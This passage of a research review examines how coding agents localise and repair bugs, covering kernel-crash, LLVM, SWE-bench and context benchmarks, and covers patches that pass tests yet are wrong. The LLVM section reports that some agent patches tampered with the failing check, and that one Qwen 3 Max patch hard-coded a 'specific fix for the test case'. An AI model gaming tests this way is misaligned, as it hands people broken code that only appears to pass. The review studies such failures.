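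Of the 188 patches that failed the tests, 127 (68%) had a defect that the researchers could trace to a false belief. The models were wrong in 5.5% of their statements about the task's requirements, 13.5% of those about how the existing code behaves, and 14.7% of those about whether a planned fix would work. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a method to check the settings for a Redis cache and assumed that the program would call it when loading the configuration. The program checks only the top-level sections, so the method never ran.

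The researchers then replayed the failed runs up to the point of submission, told the agent which belief was false and let it revise the patch. The agent fixed the related defect in 89% of cases. But even when the researchers corrected every false belief they had found, only 22 of the 188 failed runs passed all the tests. They attribute this to other defects that remained in the patches, or to tests that did not cover the behaviour the agent had fixed.

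## Linux kernel repair when the model is told where to edit

Kim and colleagues had to infer from each trajectory how far an agent had got before it failed, and the result depended on thresholds and on how they credited edits that the agent later undid. A location oracle avoids that inference because researchers name the files or functions that the reference patch changes in the prompt and ask for a fix. The repair rate should rise sharply if the model had been failing because it couldn't find the code, but if the rate barely moves, the difficulty lies in writing the fix.

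Telling a model which files to edit doesn't completely separate localisation from repair. *OdinEval* (2026), a repair benchmark for the Odin programming language, includes a file oracle but warns that a fix may require code outside the named files, and that the model still doesn't know which lines to edit. A file oracle therefore removes much of the search for where to edit, but not the search for other code that a developer would read to understand the bug.

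The original SWE-bench experiments of 2023 included a condition called "oracle retrieval", which told the model where to edit and roughly doubled Claude 2's very low resolve rate. In *Beyond Localization*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three newer repair systems the files and line ranges of the reference patch, but not the new code, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. All three improved and did much better than Claude 2, but each still resolved fewer than half of the tasks. When Zhao and colleagues put the systems behind a common prompt format, the gains stayed large for two of them, but the third, Agentless, was more sensitive to how the prompt was built. The results of an oracle experiment therefore also depend on how well the prompt conveys the location.

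### Eighty kernel crashes

*SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) surveys how Linux kernel bugs get from discovery to repair and includes an oracle repair experiment, in which the model is told where to edit. The bugs come from syzbot, a Google service that continuously runs the kernel on generated inputs and reports the crashes. From 6,946 crashes that developers had since fixed, Bai, She and colleagues sampled 80 whose first fix the developers had to revise.

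The evaluation covered thirteen configurations. Eleven had to find the code to edit themselves, including a single prompt with no agent, several repair agents designed for ordinary software, a kernel agent called CrashFixer, and the Claude Fable 5 and Codex 5.6 coding agents at high reasoning effort. The other two used oracles from *KGym* (2024), an earlier platform for testing models on kernel crashes. One oracle gave the files to edit, and the other also gave the functions.

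Bai and colleagues scored location in three ways: whether a patch touched at least one file from the developers' fix, whether it touched exactly the same files, and whether it touched exactly the same functions. The two exact scores are stricter than recall because a patch fails if it touches even one extra file or function.

| Configuration | Any correct file | Exact files | Exact functions | Fixed, of 80 | Partly fixed, of 80 |
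|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 65% | 48% | 15% | 2 | 21 |
| RGym ExplorationAgent | 56% | 44% | 14% | 4 | 16 |
| CrashFixer | 61% | 45% | 14% | 5 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 agent | 62% | 45% | 15% | 3 | 19 |
| Codex 5.6 agent | 64% | 46% | 16% | 4 | 17 |
| Oracle: files | 100% | 95% | 21% | 0 | 10 |
| Oracle: files and functions | 95% | 80% | 64% | 2 | 4 |

The six configurations left out of the table edited a correct file for 55–66% of the bugs but fixed only between 0 and 3 bugs each. Bai and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is "synthesizing a correct fix, not finding where it goes".

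The file oracle alone only weakly supports that. Even when given the right files, the model edited exactly the same functions as the developers in only 21% of cases. Finding the right function within a file is hard in the kernel. Bai, Alghythee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash-to-Patch*, studied the same collection of crashes and found that developers fixed 77.5% of them in the file that crashed but only 3.1% in the function that crashed.

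The function oracle is better evidence. A score of 64% means about 51 patches edited exactly the functions the developers had edited. At most 2 of them fixed the bug, so at least 49 were in the right place but had a wrong or incomplete fix.

### A judge in place of tests

SWE-bench can grade a patch with the project's tests, but for a kernel crash the only test is usually a reproducer, a small program that triggers the crash. A patch can pass by preventing the crash without fixing the underlying bug. Bai and colleagues therefore asked two language models to judge whether each patch resolved the same root cause as the merged fix, and to give a written reason. Two of the researchers settled every case where the models disagreed.

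To check the judge, two researchers independently graded 100 of the patches. They agreed with the judge on 89% and with each other on 94%. On patches that the team could build and run, the judge's verdict matched the reproducer's result in 32 of 36 cases.

These figures are much better evidence for the judge's verdicts on failed patches than for its verdicts on successful ones. Across all thirteen configurations, the judge rated 28 of 1,040 patches as fixed and 183 as partly fixed. A judge that rejected every patch would have matched those verdicts about 80% of the time. If the 100 patches were a random sample, only about three of them had been rated as fixed.

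Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, used a stricter judge for a live benchmark of kernel crashes. The judge accepts a patch only if its structure and logic match the developers' patch, apart from details such as variable names. On 79 patches already compared by hand, it was right 90% of the time. It recognised 20 of the 25 equivalent patches and wrongly accepted 3 others. Errors of that size would matter a great deal in an experiment where the best score is 5 out of 80 (6%), but they could hardly turn that score into a high repair rate.

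### The model behind the oracle results

The 5 bugs that CrashFixer fixed are hard to compare with the 0 fixed with the file oracle, because Bai and colleagues don't name the model that ran with the oracles. The choice of model matters, since they report that a weaker base model, GPT-4o-mini, fixed 0 or 1 of the 80, and that results improved only with a stronger model and real code search. They also did not run the Claude Fable 5 or Codex 5.6 agents with an oracle.

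The partial fixes suggest that the conditions differed in more than location. The single prompt fixed or partly fixed 23 bugs without any help, compared with 10 for the file oracle and 6 for the function oracle. Knowing the right function might occasionally mislead a model, but it is unlikely to remove three quarters of its successes. A weaker model or a poorer prompt seems a more likely cause. The oracle rows are therefore good evidence that one particular setup could not write kernel fixes, but they are a poor guide to how many bugs the strongest agents would fix if told where to look.

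Huang and colleagues describe CrashFixer as an agent that runs only with an oracle and whose code is not public, yet Bai and colleagues list it among the configurations without an oracle. Its 61% score for touching a correct file suggests that Bai and colleagues adapted or rebuilt it with a search step.

The counts are also small. Even the widest gap in fixes, 5 against 0 on the same 80 bugs, gives p = 0.06 on a sign test, so the ranking of the agents means little. The sample is also harder than usual. Only 21% of the fixes whose history Bai and colleagues could reconstruct needed more than one version. But needing a revision is an imperfect sign of difficulty, because Bai, Alghythee and colleagues found that the most common reason for one was a problem with the message describing the change (27.4%), just ahead of correctness (25.4%).

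### The same agent with and without the oracle

Huang and colleagues tested mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro on 534 kernel bugs, both with and without telling it which files to edit, and averaged three runs for each condition. The 80-crash experiment lacks this comparison.

| Condition | Crash no longer occurs | Equivalent to the developers' patch |
|---|---|---|
| Without the oracle | 75.0% | 15.3% |
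| With the right files | 69.4% | 17.2% |

Without the oracle, the overlap between the agent's files and the developers' files averaged only 64% (files in both sets divided by files in either), so the oracle had plenty of room to help. But with it, the share of equivalent patches rose by less than two points, and part of that rise may be due to chance. This is consistent with GPT-5's gain of 4.6 points on SWE-bench Verified when it received confirmation that it had opened the right file.

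The fall in resolved crashes looks odd. Huang and colleagues think it happened because an agent pointed at the right files is less likely to suppress the crash somewhere else. The oracle may also have steered the agent away from valid fixes in other files, and the data can't rule this out.

Huang and colleagues place the rate of correct patches between the two columns, because a correct patch must stop the crash and an equivalent patch is very likely correct. That range is wide, but even its lower end is well above the 0–6% that Bai and colleagues found. Their bugs were harder, which probably accounts for some of the difference, and the lack of feedback may also contribute. Agents in the 534-bug experiment could compile the kernel and run the reproducer before submitting, but Bai and colleagues could not provide this at their scale.

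Huang and colleagues also found that this feedback raised the share of resolved crashes from 58.1% to 75.0%, but the share of patches equivalent to the developers' own barely changed, from 15.0% to 15.3%. Feedback would thus have helped the agents in the 80-crash experiment stop more crashes. It is less clear that it would have helped them satisfy a judge who asks about the root cause, although the equivalence test misses correct patches that work differently from the developers' own.

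### Rules that no test states

Bai and colleagues blame the low repair rate on implicit invariants, rules that kernel code must always obey but that no test or specification records. Many concern code that runs on several processors at once. A lock lets one thread use a piece of data while others wait. If one thread holds lock A and waits for B while another holds B and waits for A, both wait forever, so all code that needs both locks should take them in the same order. In one example, the normal path through the kernel's `io_uring` subsystem took two locks in one order, and a rarely used reporting path took them in the opposite order. Each path looks fine by itself, so a developer has to compare them to see the bug.

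Reference counts create similar problems. The kernel counts how many parts of the program are using an object and frees it when the count reaches zero. One networking fix increased the count on an object so that it would not be freed while the code closed a socket. But sockets in one state have no such object, so a second patch had to make the increase conditional. At least 4.1% of the fixes in the collection repair an earlier fix in the same collection.

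Object lifetimes also depend on the order of events. Bai, Alghythee and colleagues describe a warning in `inet_autobind()` that was caused by the network tunnel code, which made a new tunnel visible to the rest of the kernel before finishing its setup. The accepted fix holds the right locks, completes the setup and only then makes the tunnel visible.

The final patch in such cases may be tiny. One fix to the HFS+ file system began as 76 lines in three files. After five versions, 32 review messages and 1,166 days, it ended as two lines that initialise two fields. Knowing which file to edit would have saved the developers little of that work.

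This is a plausible explanation for the failed patches, but Bai and colleagues did not measure how many of them broke an unwritten rule. Using keywords and the structure of each fix, they labelled 19.3% of all the bugs as involving concurrency and 8.4% as involving implicit invariants. Such labels must miss many cases, but both shares are far below the failure rate of at least 94%. Some failures that look like badly written patches may also be failures to find the second code path, which a list of files to edit would not necessarily include.

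Bai, Alghythee and colleagues tested whether knowledge of past reviews helps. A coding agent given a crash report and an early candidate patch fixed 1 of 6 recent bugs. It fixed 4 when it also received similar past fixes and reviewers' comments, and 5 with advice from a model trained on such histories. With advice from a second trained model, it fixed only 3, and six bugs are too few to establish much. The advice also indicated whether the crash site was the right place to edit, so the experiment did not separate the effect of knowing the rules from that of help with location.

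### Compiler bugs

In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) separated finding from fixing in another way. They tested five models on 229 bugs in the code optimiser of LLVM, the compiler infrastructure behind languages such as C++ and Rust. The prompt named the faulty component, which is less help than naming the files or functions. An LLVM maintainer then reviewed every patch that passed the tests. The table shows results for four of the models, with mini-SWE-agent and with llvm-autofix-mini, an agent the researchers built for LLVM.

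| Agent and model | File recall | Function recall | Passed the tests | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-4o | 59.2% | 29.9% | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 61.4% | 32.7% | 21.0% | 6.6% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Qwen 3 Max | 64.2% | 36.0% | 24.4% | 8.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.5% | 36.2% | 38.9% | 14.4% |
| llvm-autofix-mini, GPT-5 | 76.3% | 42.4% | 51.5% | 20.1% |

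In the same agent, Qwen 3 Max and DeepSeek V3.2 had almost identical recall for files and functions. DeepSeek nevertheless passed the tests on 38.9% of the bugs, compared with 24.4% for Qwen, and the maintainer accepted its patches for 14.4% of the bugs, compared with 8.7% for Qwen. GPT-4o was about five points behind DeepSeek on file recall but had roughly an eighth as many valid fixes. A localisation score would therefore have been a poor way to choose between these models. They date from 2024 and 2025, so the absolute rates are probably out of date.

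Location still matters in LLVM, where the agent with the highest function recall also fixed the most bugs, although recall was low throughout. GPT-5 passed the tests on 51.5% of the bugs, but its average function recall was 42.4%, so some of its passing patches must have missed functions that the developers changed. One such patch edited `FunctionAttrs.cpp` when the fault was in `ValueTracking.cpp`.

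The maintainer sorted the invalid patches into three kinds: those that tampered with the check that had failed, those in the wrong place, and those in the right place with a faulty fix. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many of each there were. Their example of the third kind is a patch by Qwen 3 Max to `ConstraintElimination.cpp`, the file that removes comparisons whose result the compiler already knows. The compiler was removing a comparison that it should have kept. Qwen added new code under the comment "Specific fix for the test case". The code keeps a comparison if it tests whether a number is greater than zero and sits at a certain position in the program, as in the reproducer. It misses the same comparison with any other constant.

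## Repair when the agent sees only the code it found

A location oracle names the code that a fix changes, but a developer usually has to read other code to work out how to change it. *ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents gather code, gives an example from Requests, a Python library for sending web requests. When a user set a session header to `None`, the library sent the word "None" to the server instead of leaving the header out. The agent Prometheus changed the line that merges the headers so that it passed only the non-empty ones to the `CaseInsensitiveDict` class. The agent had read two of the class's methods but not its constructor, which can't accept data in the form the agent supplied, and 26 tests failed. The reference patch leaves the merge alone and removes the empty headers afterwards.

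The agent failed because it hadn't read a piece of code that it needed, but its patch would probably still get a perfect score for function-level localisation. Under Kim and colleagues' measures, the failure would probably count as one of edit quality, because their read recall covers only the functions that the reference patch changes. If many failures are like this, localisation limits repair more than the failure counts and oracle experiments suggest.

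### The code that successful runs read

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Explore*, built a benchmark around the code an agent needs to read. It has 848 issues from 203 repositories in ten programming languages, and about two thirds of the issues are in Python. For every issue, at least two runs by strong models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had produced a patch that passed the tests. Zhang and colleagues used those runs to build an answer key:

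1. Extract the lines of code that each successful run displayed.
2. Keep the lines that all of the successful runs for that issue had read.
3. Ask a language model whether any of the other lines were essential, and add those.
4. Check the resulting regions by hand and remove any that have no clear bearing on the issue.

The result, called the core context, averages 1,578 lines in 4.3 files, whereas the reference patches edit only 1.4 files on average. Most files in the answer key are therefore files the agents read but did not need to change.

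The benchmark tests explorers, which can be keyword searches, coding agents or specialised localisation tools. An explorer receives the issue and the repository and returns up to five regions in order of relevance, each a file path and a range of lines. It doesn't write a patch. The main scores are:

- File hit rate: the share of the core files that appear in the explorer's list.
- Line recall: the share of the core lines that the returned regions cover.
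- Context efficiency: the share of the returned lines that are in the core context or that a successful run had otherwise read.

Zhang and colleagues tested five general coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with GPT-5.4 as the model in each. The agents' file hit rates were 0.64–0.68, but their line recall was only 0.14–0.19. This pattern changed little across six models in mini-SWE-agent, where line recall never rose above 0.19.

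A line recall of 0.15 is better than it sounds because the core context is long. It has 4.7 regions on average, typically of about 340 lines each, partly because agents often open whole files. An explorer that returns five functions can't cover much of that. Even when Zhang and colleagues submitted the core context itself as the answer, its first 500 lines covered only 58% of the core lines on average.

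In one of their own examples, a scikit-learn scoring function multiplied two 32-bit integers, and the product overflowed when they were large. The core context for this issue is lines 850–870 of the source file and five lines of a test file, 26 lines in total. The localisation tool AutoCodeRover returned lines 787–859, the whole faulty function. Only ten of those lines are in the core context, so its line recall is 10/26, or 0.38. The other 11 core lines in the source file come after the function ends. Its file hit rate is 0.5 because it didn't return the test file. Despite these scores, AutoCodeRover had returned all the code needed to write the fix, which is to convert the integers to a larger type before multiplying them.

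Line recall is also higher when the answer key is smaller and agents can list any number of regions. In *ContextBench*, the relevant code averages about 460 lines per task, and four models had line recall between 0.31 and 0.61. Agents do miss relevant lines inside the right files, but the 14–19% figure depends heavily on the five-region limit and on how much code the successful runs opened.

### Hiding the rest of the repository

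Making an agent work without the missing lines is a better way to judge whether they matter. Zhang and colleagues gave the same repair agent only the regions that each explorer had selected. In the files the explorer had chosen, they replaced all other lines with blanks so that the line numbers stayed the same. They hid the remaining files.

The repair agent was mini-SWE-agent, and the resolve rates below are averages for two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 150 of the issues. BM25 and TF-IDF are keyword searches, and CoSIL is a localisation tool that follows the links between pieces of code.

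| Source of the visible code | File hit rate | Line recall | Context efficiency | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random regions | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 4.7% |
| BM25 | 0.079 | 0.021 | 0.087 | 12.7% |
| TF-IDF | 0.140 | 0.049 | 0.190 | 26.0% |
| AweAgent | 0.682 | 0.140 | 0.829 | 41.3% |
| Claude Code | 0.667 | 0.154 | 0.829 | 48.0% |
| Codex | 0.649 | 0.194 | 0.762 | 50.3% |
| CoSIL | 0.544 | 0.788 | 0.898 | 59.3% |
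| Core context | 0.923 | 0.953 | 1.000 | 59.7% |

The core context scores slightly below 1 on the first two measures, probably because some issues have more than five core regions.

Finding relevant code clearly matters, since the resolve rate rises from 5% to 60% as the visible code improves. CoSIL's result is the best evidence that file-level scores leave out something important for repair. CoSIL found fewer of the core files than Codex did, but the repair agent's resolve rate was nine points higher with CoSIL's regions. CoSIL often returns whole files, so the agent could see nearly all the relevant lines in the files it did find. But CoSIL may also have shown the agent far more code than Codex did, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the amount of code from that of its relevance.

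Zhang and colleagues report that the exploration scores correlate strongly with the resolve rate. Pearson's r, which measures how well a straight line fits the data, is 0.95 for context efficiency and 0.93 for file hit rate. But the keyword searches and random regions score far below the agents on every measure, and a few distant points like these can produce a high r by themselves. Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the explorers, is lower, at 0.74 for context efficiency and 0.70 for file hit rate.

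The scores poorly predict which coding agent's regions are more useful. Of the five general agents, AweAgent had the highest file hit rate and tied with Claude Code for the highest context efficiency, but its regions led to the lowest resolve rate. With 150 issues, each rate has a standard error of up to about four percentage points, so even the gap between AweAgent and Codex may partly be chance.

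Replacing Codex's regions with the core context raised the success rate by about nine points, but about 40% of the runs still failed. At least two earlier runs had resolved each of these issues. This suggests that writing the fix is a larger obstacle than finding the code.

Some of those 40 points may still come from missing code. Two successful runs can rely on different evidence, and the core context leaves out most of the code that only one of them read. The repair agent may also be weaker than the models that resolved the issue before, or less lucky on that attempt. The experiment doesn't test the same agent with the whole repository, so it can't show how many of the failures the missing code caused.

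### Showing only part of the core context

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the core regions the agent could see, from 0 to 100% in steps of 25%, on an easier and a harder sample of 150 issues each. On the easier issues, the resolve rate stayed low up to 50% and then jumped at 75%. They conclude that a model often needs several pieces of evidence together before it can write the fix.

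That is plausible. To fix the Requests bug, for example, the agent needed both the merging code and the constructor. But rounding may have exaggerated the jump. An issue has fewer than five core regions on average, and 75% of two or three regions isn't a whole number. If the researchers rounded up, the agent would have seen the full context for many small issues in the 75% condition.

On the harder issues, the resolve rate depended much less on how much of the core context was visible. Better exploration therefore seems to help most on issues the model can already fix.

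In another version of the test, Zhang and colleagues filled the space left by the missing regions with random code from the same repository. The added code made little difference once 75% of the core context was visible. This result only partly supports the conclusion that agents should "Filter less, read more," which The Decoder draws in its news report on the benchmark, *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*. Random code is probably easy to ignore, whereas the irrelevant code an agent selects usually looks relevant.

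### Agents that can search again

The repair agent in this experiment couldn't look for anything the explorer had missed. Some real systems have a similar restriction. Agentless, for example, runs in fixed stages, and its repair stage works with whatever the localisation stage passes on. When *IssueExec* replaced only the localisation stage of Agentless, the resolve rate on SWE-bench Lite rose from 32.0% to 37.7%, or 17 more tasks. *A^2Agent* (2026) paired the Agentless repair stage with several localisation methods, and the resolve rate rose with localisation quality. These experiments are good evidence that better localisation causes more repairs, because nothing else in the system changed.

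The link between localisation and repair can be much weaker when the two steps are separate. *Scrouting* (2026) describes a system in which a small model scouts the repository before a coding agent gets the task. The scout found 57.5% of the reference files on the 159 tasks the system solved, and 55.2% on the 107 it failed. The difference may be small because an agent that can search for itself can find files the scout missed.

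Search may also be harder outside the benchmarks. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) changed how the repositories in SWE-bench Verified look without changing how the code behaves. Pass@1 fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, depending on the model. Agents also took more actions, and 82–84% of the extra actions were for exploration and localisation. This suggests that agents find code more easily in public projects they already know, though it doesn't prove that poor search caused the extra failures.

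### Code that agents read but did not use

An agent can also open the right code and then fail to use it. *ContextBench* measures this on 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories. Human annotators started from the reference patch and traced the functions, classes and data that it depends on, keeping only what a developer would need. To check that they had kept enough, the researchers gave GPT-5 only this code and five attempts at a patch. If none passed the tests, other annotators repeated the annotation.

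This answer key starts from a single human fix, so the researchers also repeated the tracing for each patch in 82 tasks that had at least two different working patches. The resulting sets of code overlapped by 95% on average. At least for these tasks, the code needed to understand a bug therefore seems to vary little between working fixes.

Before submitting a patch, each agent had to list the code it used to write the patch. The usage drop is the share of the relevant code that the agent had opened but left off this list. The table shows four models in mini-SWE-agent, with recall and precision calculated from the lists.

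| Model | Line recall | Line precision | Usage drop | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.588 | 0.374 | 0.196 | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.606 | 0.301 | 0.179 | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 0.404 | 0.485 | 0.435 | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.313 | 0.529 | 0.431 | 36.4% |

The two models with the larger usage drops resolved fewer tasks, and *ContextBench* suggests that the lost context explains their lower scores. The evidence for this is weak, because there are only four models and a stronger model would probably be better at both choosing code and writing patches. The measure also relies on the agent's own account, and the agent may have considered a function it left off the list or listed one it didn't understand.

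Comparing GPT-5 across five scaffolds avoids the problem of comparing different models. Line recall ranged from 0.46 to 0.61, but the resolve rate ranged only from 45% to 51%. Mini-SWE-agent had a higher recall than SWE-agent (0.61 versus 0.48) but resolved slightly fewer tasks (47.2% versus 49.0%).

Another case shows how a location score that gives credit for any correct file can hide a search failure. Django ignored a time zone setting when a project used several databases, and the fault affected the code for MySQL, SQLite and Oracle. The OpenHands agent searched for a function name that appears only in the MySQL code. It reproduced the bug in SQLite but fixed only MySQL. It had listed the SQLite and Oracle directories but never opened them.

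### Adding a diagnosis to the location

If agents often find the right code but misunderstand it, an explanation should help more than a file name. *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a localisation tool that supplies both. A language model searches the repository and returns line ranges, each with an explanation of the location, the root cause, an idea for the fix, and notes on dependencies and tests. For one Django bug, the tool identified two lines of a check that wrongly rejected a valid way of sorting records, explained what the check failed to cover, and suggested how to change it.

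Tamoyan and colleagues gave these findings to five models in SWE-agent and OpenHands, and report an average gain of 5.95 points on SWE-bench Verified. That figure is too high because it uses the better result from two versions of the method for each of the ten combinations of model and scaffold. One version keeps a finding only if GPT-5.2 rated it highly after seeing the reference patch, which doesn't exist for a new bug. Without this filter, the average gain was 4.39 points, and the gain was statistically significant in five of the ten combinations.

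The table gives resolve rates in SWE-agent. In the fourth column, the agent received a finding from a different issue. In the last column, GPT-5.2 wrote the finding after seeing the reference patch.

| Model | No help | SHERLOC's finding | Finding for another issue | Finding based on the reference patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 38.8% | 49.4% | 33.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 44.7% | 54.0% | 40.2% | 76.0% |
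| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 45.2% | 53.2% | 43.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.0% | 63.0% | 58.6% | 86.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.4% | 70.4% | 61.0% | 89.2% |

The weaker models gained 8 to 11 points, while the strongest, MiniMax, lost 4. MiniMax was already good at finding the right files, so it had less to gain from correct findings, and wrong ones could still mislead it. A finding for an unrelated issue lowered its score by 13 points, which shows how much agents rely on what their instructions contain.

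Qwen3-Coder-480B resolved 63.0% of the tasks both with and without the findings, even though the findings cut the tokens it used before its first edit by about two thirds. Location may still matter to this model, because gains and losses can cancel out, as its results in OpenHands show. The overall gain there was only one point, but its resolve rate rose from 74.8% to 80.4% on the 317 issues where GPT-5.2 had rated the finding highly and fell from 38.5% to 31.3% on the rest.

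A nearly perfect explanation raised the resolve rate by 15 to 32 points (last column), far more than the 4.6 points GPT-5 gained when Kim and colleagues confirmed that it had opened the right file. The models differ, so the comparison is rough. A finding based on the reference patch can also describe the fix itself, which makes the repair much easier for reasons unrelated to location.

Tamoyan and colleagues tried to separate the effects of a finding's parts by keeping the locations the same and removing some of the text. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the resolve rate was 54.0% with the full finding, 50.8% with only the location explanation and root cause, and 51.2% with only the idea for the fix. These differences are small, and the experiment has no condition that gives the locations without any text, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the diagnosis. *CodeScout* (2026) supplies locations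 alone and reports a gain of 3.8% for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in an OpenHands agent.

SHERLOC named exactly the right files on 371 issues, so a file-level score would be perfect for all of them. The agents resolved 82.5% of the issues where its line ranges covered every part of the code that the reference patch edits, and 59.9% of the rest. This gap of 22.6 points probably overstates the effect of the missing lines, because a small fix in one place is easier to cover and to write.

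### Comparing location with other information

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, compared edit locations directly with other kinds of help. They gave SWE-agent one piece of perfect information at a time:

- Edit location: the file, function and line range of each change in the reference patch.
- Execution context: the chain of function calls that leads to the bug, with the surrounding code.
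- API usage: the function calls that the reference patch adds or changes, with the definitions of those functions.
- Reproduction test: the fail-to-pass tests and the command that runs them.
- Regression test: the names of the pass-to-pass tests and the command that runs them.

All five kinds of information helped. On two newer benchmarks, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-bench Pro, the reproduction test helped most, followed by execution context and API usage at about the same level, then edit location, then the regression test. On SWE-bench Verified, edit location ranked second.

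Some of this help includes information an agent couldn't find by reading the repository. The reproduction tests are the same ones used to grade the patch, and the list of function calls contains part of the answer. Execution context is a fairer comparison, although it can overlap with edit location. When a failing test produced no useful error trace, Li and colleagues recorded the calls that led to the place the reference patch edits. Traces from real errors, which don't depend on knowing that place, helped more. So on the newer benchmarks, agents gained more from seeing how the program reached the bug than from a list of the lines to change.

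## SWE-bench patches that pass the tests and are wrong

The resolve rates in these repair experiments probably include some false passes. The SymPy patch that switched off a check for imaginary numbers shows how a patch can pass the tests and still be wrong.

### A SymPy patch with two good scores

SymPy normally simplifies expressions as it builds them, so 1 + 1 becomes 2, unless the `evaluate` setting is off. In the task sympy-22714, a user turned the setting off and tried to create the point (1, 2), but SymPy stopped with the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted".

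The error came from a check on the coordinates of new points. For each numerical coordinate `a`, the check computed the imaginary part, `im(a)`, and raised the error if Python treated the result as true. With evaluation on, `im(1)` becomes 0, which Python treats as false, but with evaluation off it remains an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true whatever its value. The check therefore rejected every point with numerical coordinates when evaluation was off.

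The reference patch replaces `im(a)` with `im(a).is_zero is False`, so SymPy raises the error only if it can determine that the imaginary part is nonzero. The agent, CodeStory, put the check under `if evaluate:`, so SymPy skips it when evaluation is off.

| Coordinates | Evaluation | Original code | Reference patch | Agent's patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, such as (1, 2) | On | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
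| Real, such as (1, 2) | Off | Raises the error (the bug) | Accepts | Accepts |
| Imaginary, such as (i, 1) | On | Raises the error | Raises the error | Raises the error |
| Imaginary, such as (i, 1) | Off | Raises the error | Raises the error | Accepts (wrong) |

The original code was wrong only for real coordinates with evaluation off. Both patches fix that case, but the agent's patch breaks another one that used to work. `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the square root of −1, raises the error under the reference patch but creates an invalid point under the agent's.

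The benchmark's tests don't catch this mistake because none of them uses an imaginary coordinate with evaluation off. The agent's patch still runs the check when evaluation is on, so a test with evaluation on can't reveal the mistake. The location scores don't reveal it either. Both patches edit the same `if` statement, so precision and recall are 1 for files and functions. At line level, recall is still 1, and precision falls to 1/2 only because the agent also had to indent the following line.

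The setting also controls whether SymPy converts decimals in points to exact fractions, as another contributor explained when Dhingra (2015) asked about it in *Checking the flag value passed with calling*, a thread on SymPy's mailing list. With the agent's patch, a user who turned the setting off to keep decimals would also lose the check for imaginary coordinates.

### Finding inputs that separate two patches

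The SymPy error is hard to see by reading the two patches, because a reviewer also has to look up how `im()` and `is_zero` behave. Wang and colleagues exposed it with PatchDiff, a tool they built to find tests on which an agent's patch and the reference patch give different results. It works as follows:

1. Skip any patch that is identical to the reference apart from comments.
2. Run all of the project's test files with each patch and record the chain of calls from each test to a function that either patch changes. The first function in the chain that isn't part of a test becomes a target. Developers call these functions directly in their tests, so they usually have clear expectations of them.
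3. Keep at most ten targets, preferring those with the fewest calls between the target and the changed code.
4. For each target, give GPT-4o-mini both patches and the code along the chain. Ask it for ten versions of a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. If a version doesn't separate the patches and some of its tests fail with both, the model gets up to two rounds to repair it.
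5. Discard tests that reach the changed code through a function that isn't a target. Run the others 20 times with each patch, and keep a test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

A person then has to decide whether the difference is an error.

Telling the model what to look for seems to help. Wang and colleagues compared PatchDiff with two general test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on 133 patches. PatchDiff distinguished 56 of them from the reference, and neither general tool distinguished any. The comparison somewhat overstates PatchDiff's advantage, because Pynguin mostly crashed and wrote tests for only 3 patches, while CoverUp wrote tests for 40.

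The main study covers 877 plausible patches that three tools submitted for SWE-bench Verified. Before using PatchDiff, Wang and colleagues ran each project's whole test suite, including the files that the benchmark leaves out. They ignored unstable tests and tests of coding style, such as checks for trailing spaces.

| Tool | Passed the benchmark's tests | Failed the project's wider tests | Behaved differently from the reference |
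|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 91 (29.3%) |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 97 (32.2%) |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 72 (27.2%) |
| All three | 877 | 68 (7.8%) | 260 (29.6%) |

The 68 patches that failed the wider tests are the simplest cases, because developers had already written tests that catch them. One patch changed how Django encodes session data under an old setting, and the existing decoding function could no longer read the result. A test of that function failed, but the benchmark doesn't run the file that contains the test. Removing the 68 patches lowers the tools' resolve rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

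PatchDiff found differences from the reference in 260 patches, only 45 of which had failed any of the developers' tests in the wider test suites.

### Different behaviour and wrong behaviour

A patch can behave differently from the reference and still be correct, so Wang and colleagues judged a sample of 77 of the 260 by hand. One author compared the patches, the issue and the test results, and discussed doubtful cases with a colleague. They judged 22 patches (28.6%) certainly wrong and 4 correct, and left the other 51 undecided.

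The undecided cases mostly involve details that the issue doesn't specify. In matplotlib-25311, users couldn't save certain figures with `pickle`, Python's standard way of storing objects, because each figure held a reference to a window on the screen. The agent's patch drops this reference, called `canvas`, when saving and leaves it empty after loading, whereas the reference patch keeps it available. The issue only requires saving to work, and Wang and colleagues found nothing in the project that establishes which behaviour is right.

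For two of the four correct patches, the difference came from a part of the reference patch unrelated to the issue. For the other two, the new test used invalid inputs for which the program has no defined behaviour.

The reference patch can even be worse than the agent's. In Python, a tuple with one element is written `(1,)`, and sympy-23262 is about code in which SymPy left out that comma. The reference patch always adds it, so an empty tuple becomes `(,)`, which is a syntax error. The agent's patch omits the comma when the tuple is empty. Wang and colleagues use this pair to illustrate two ways of making the same change, but the agent's version looks like the correct one for empty tuples.

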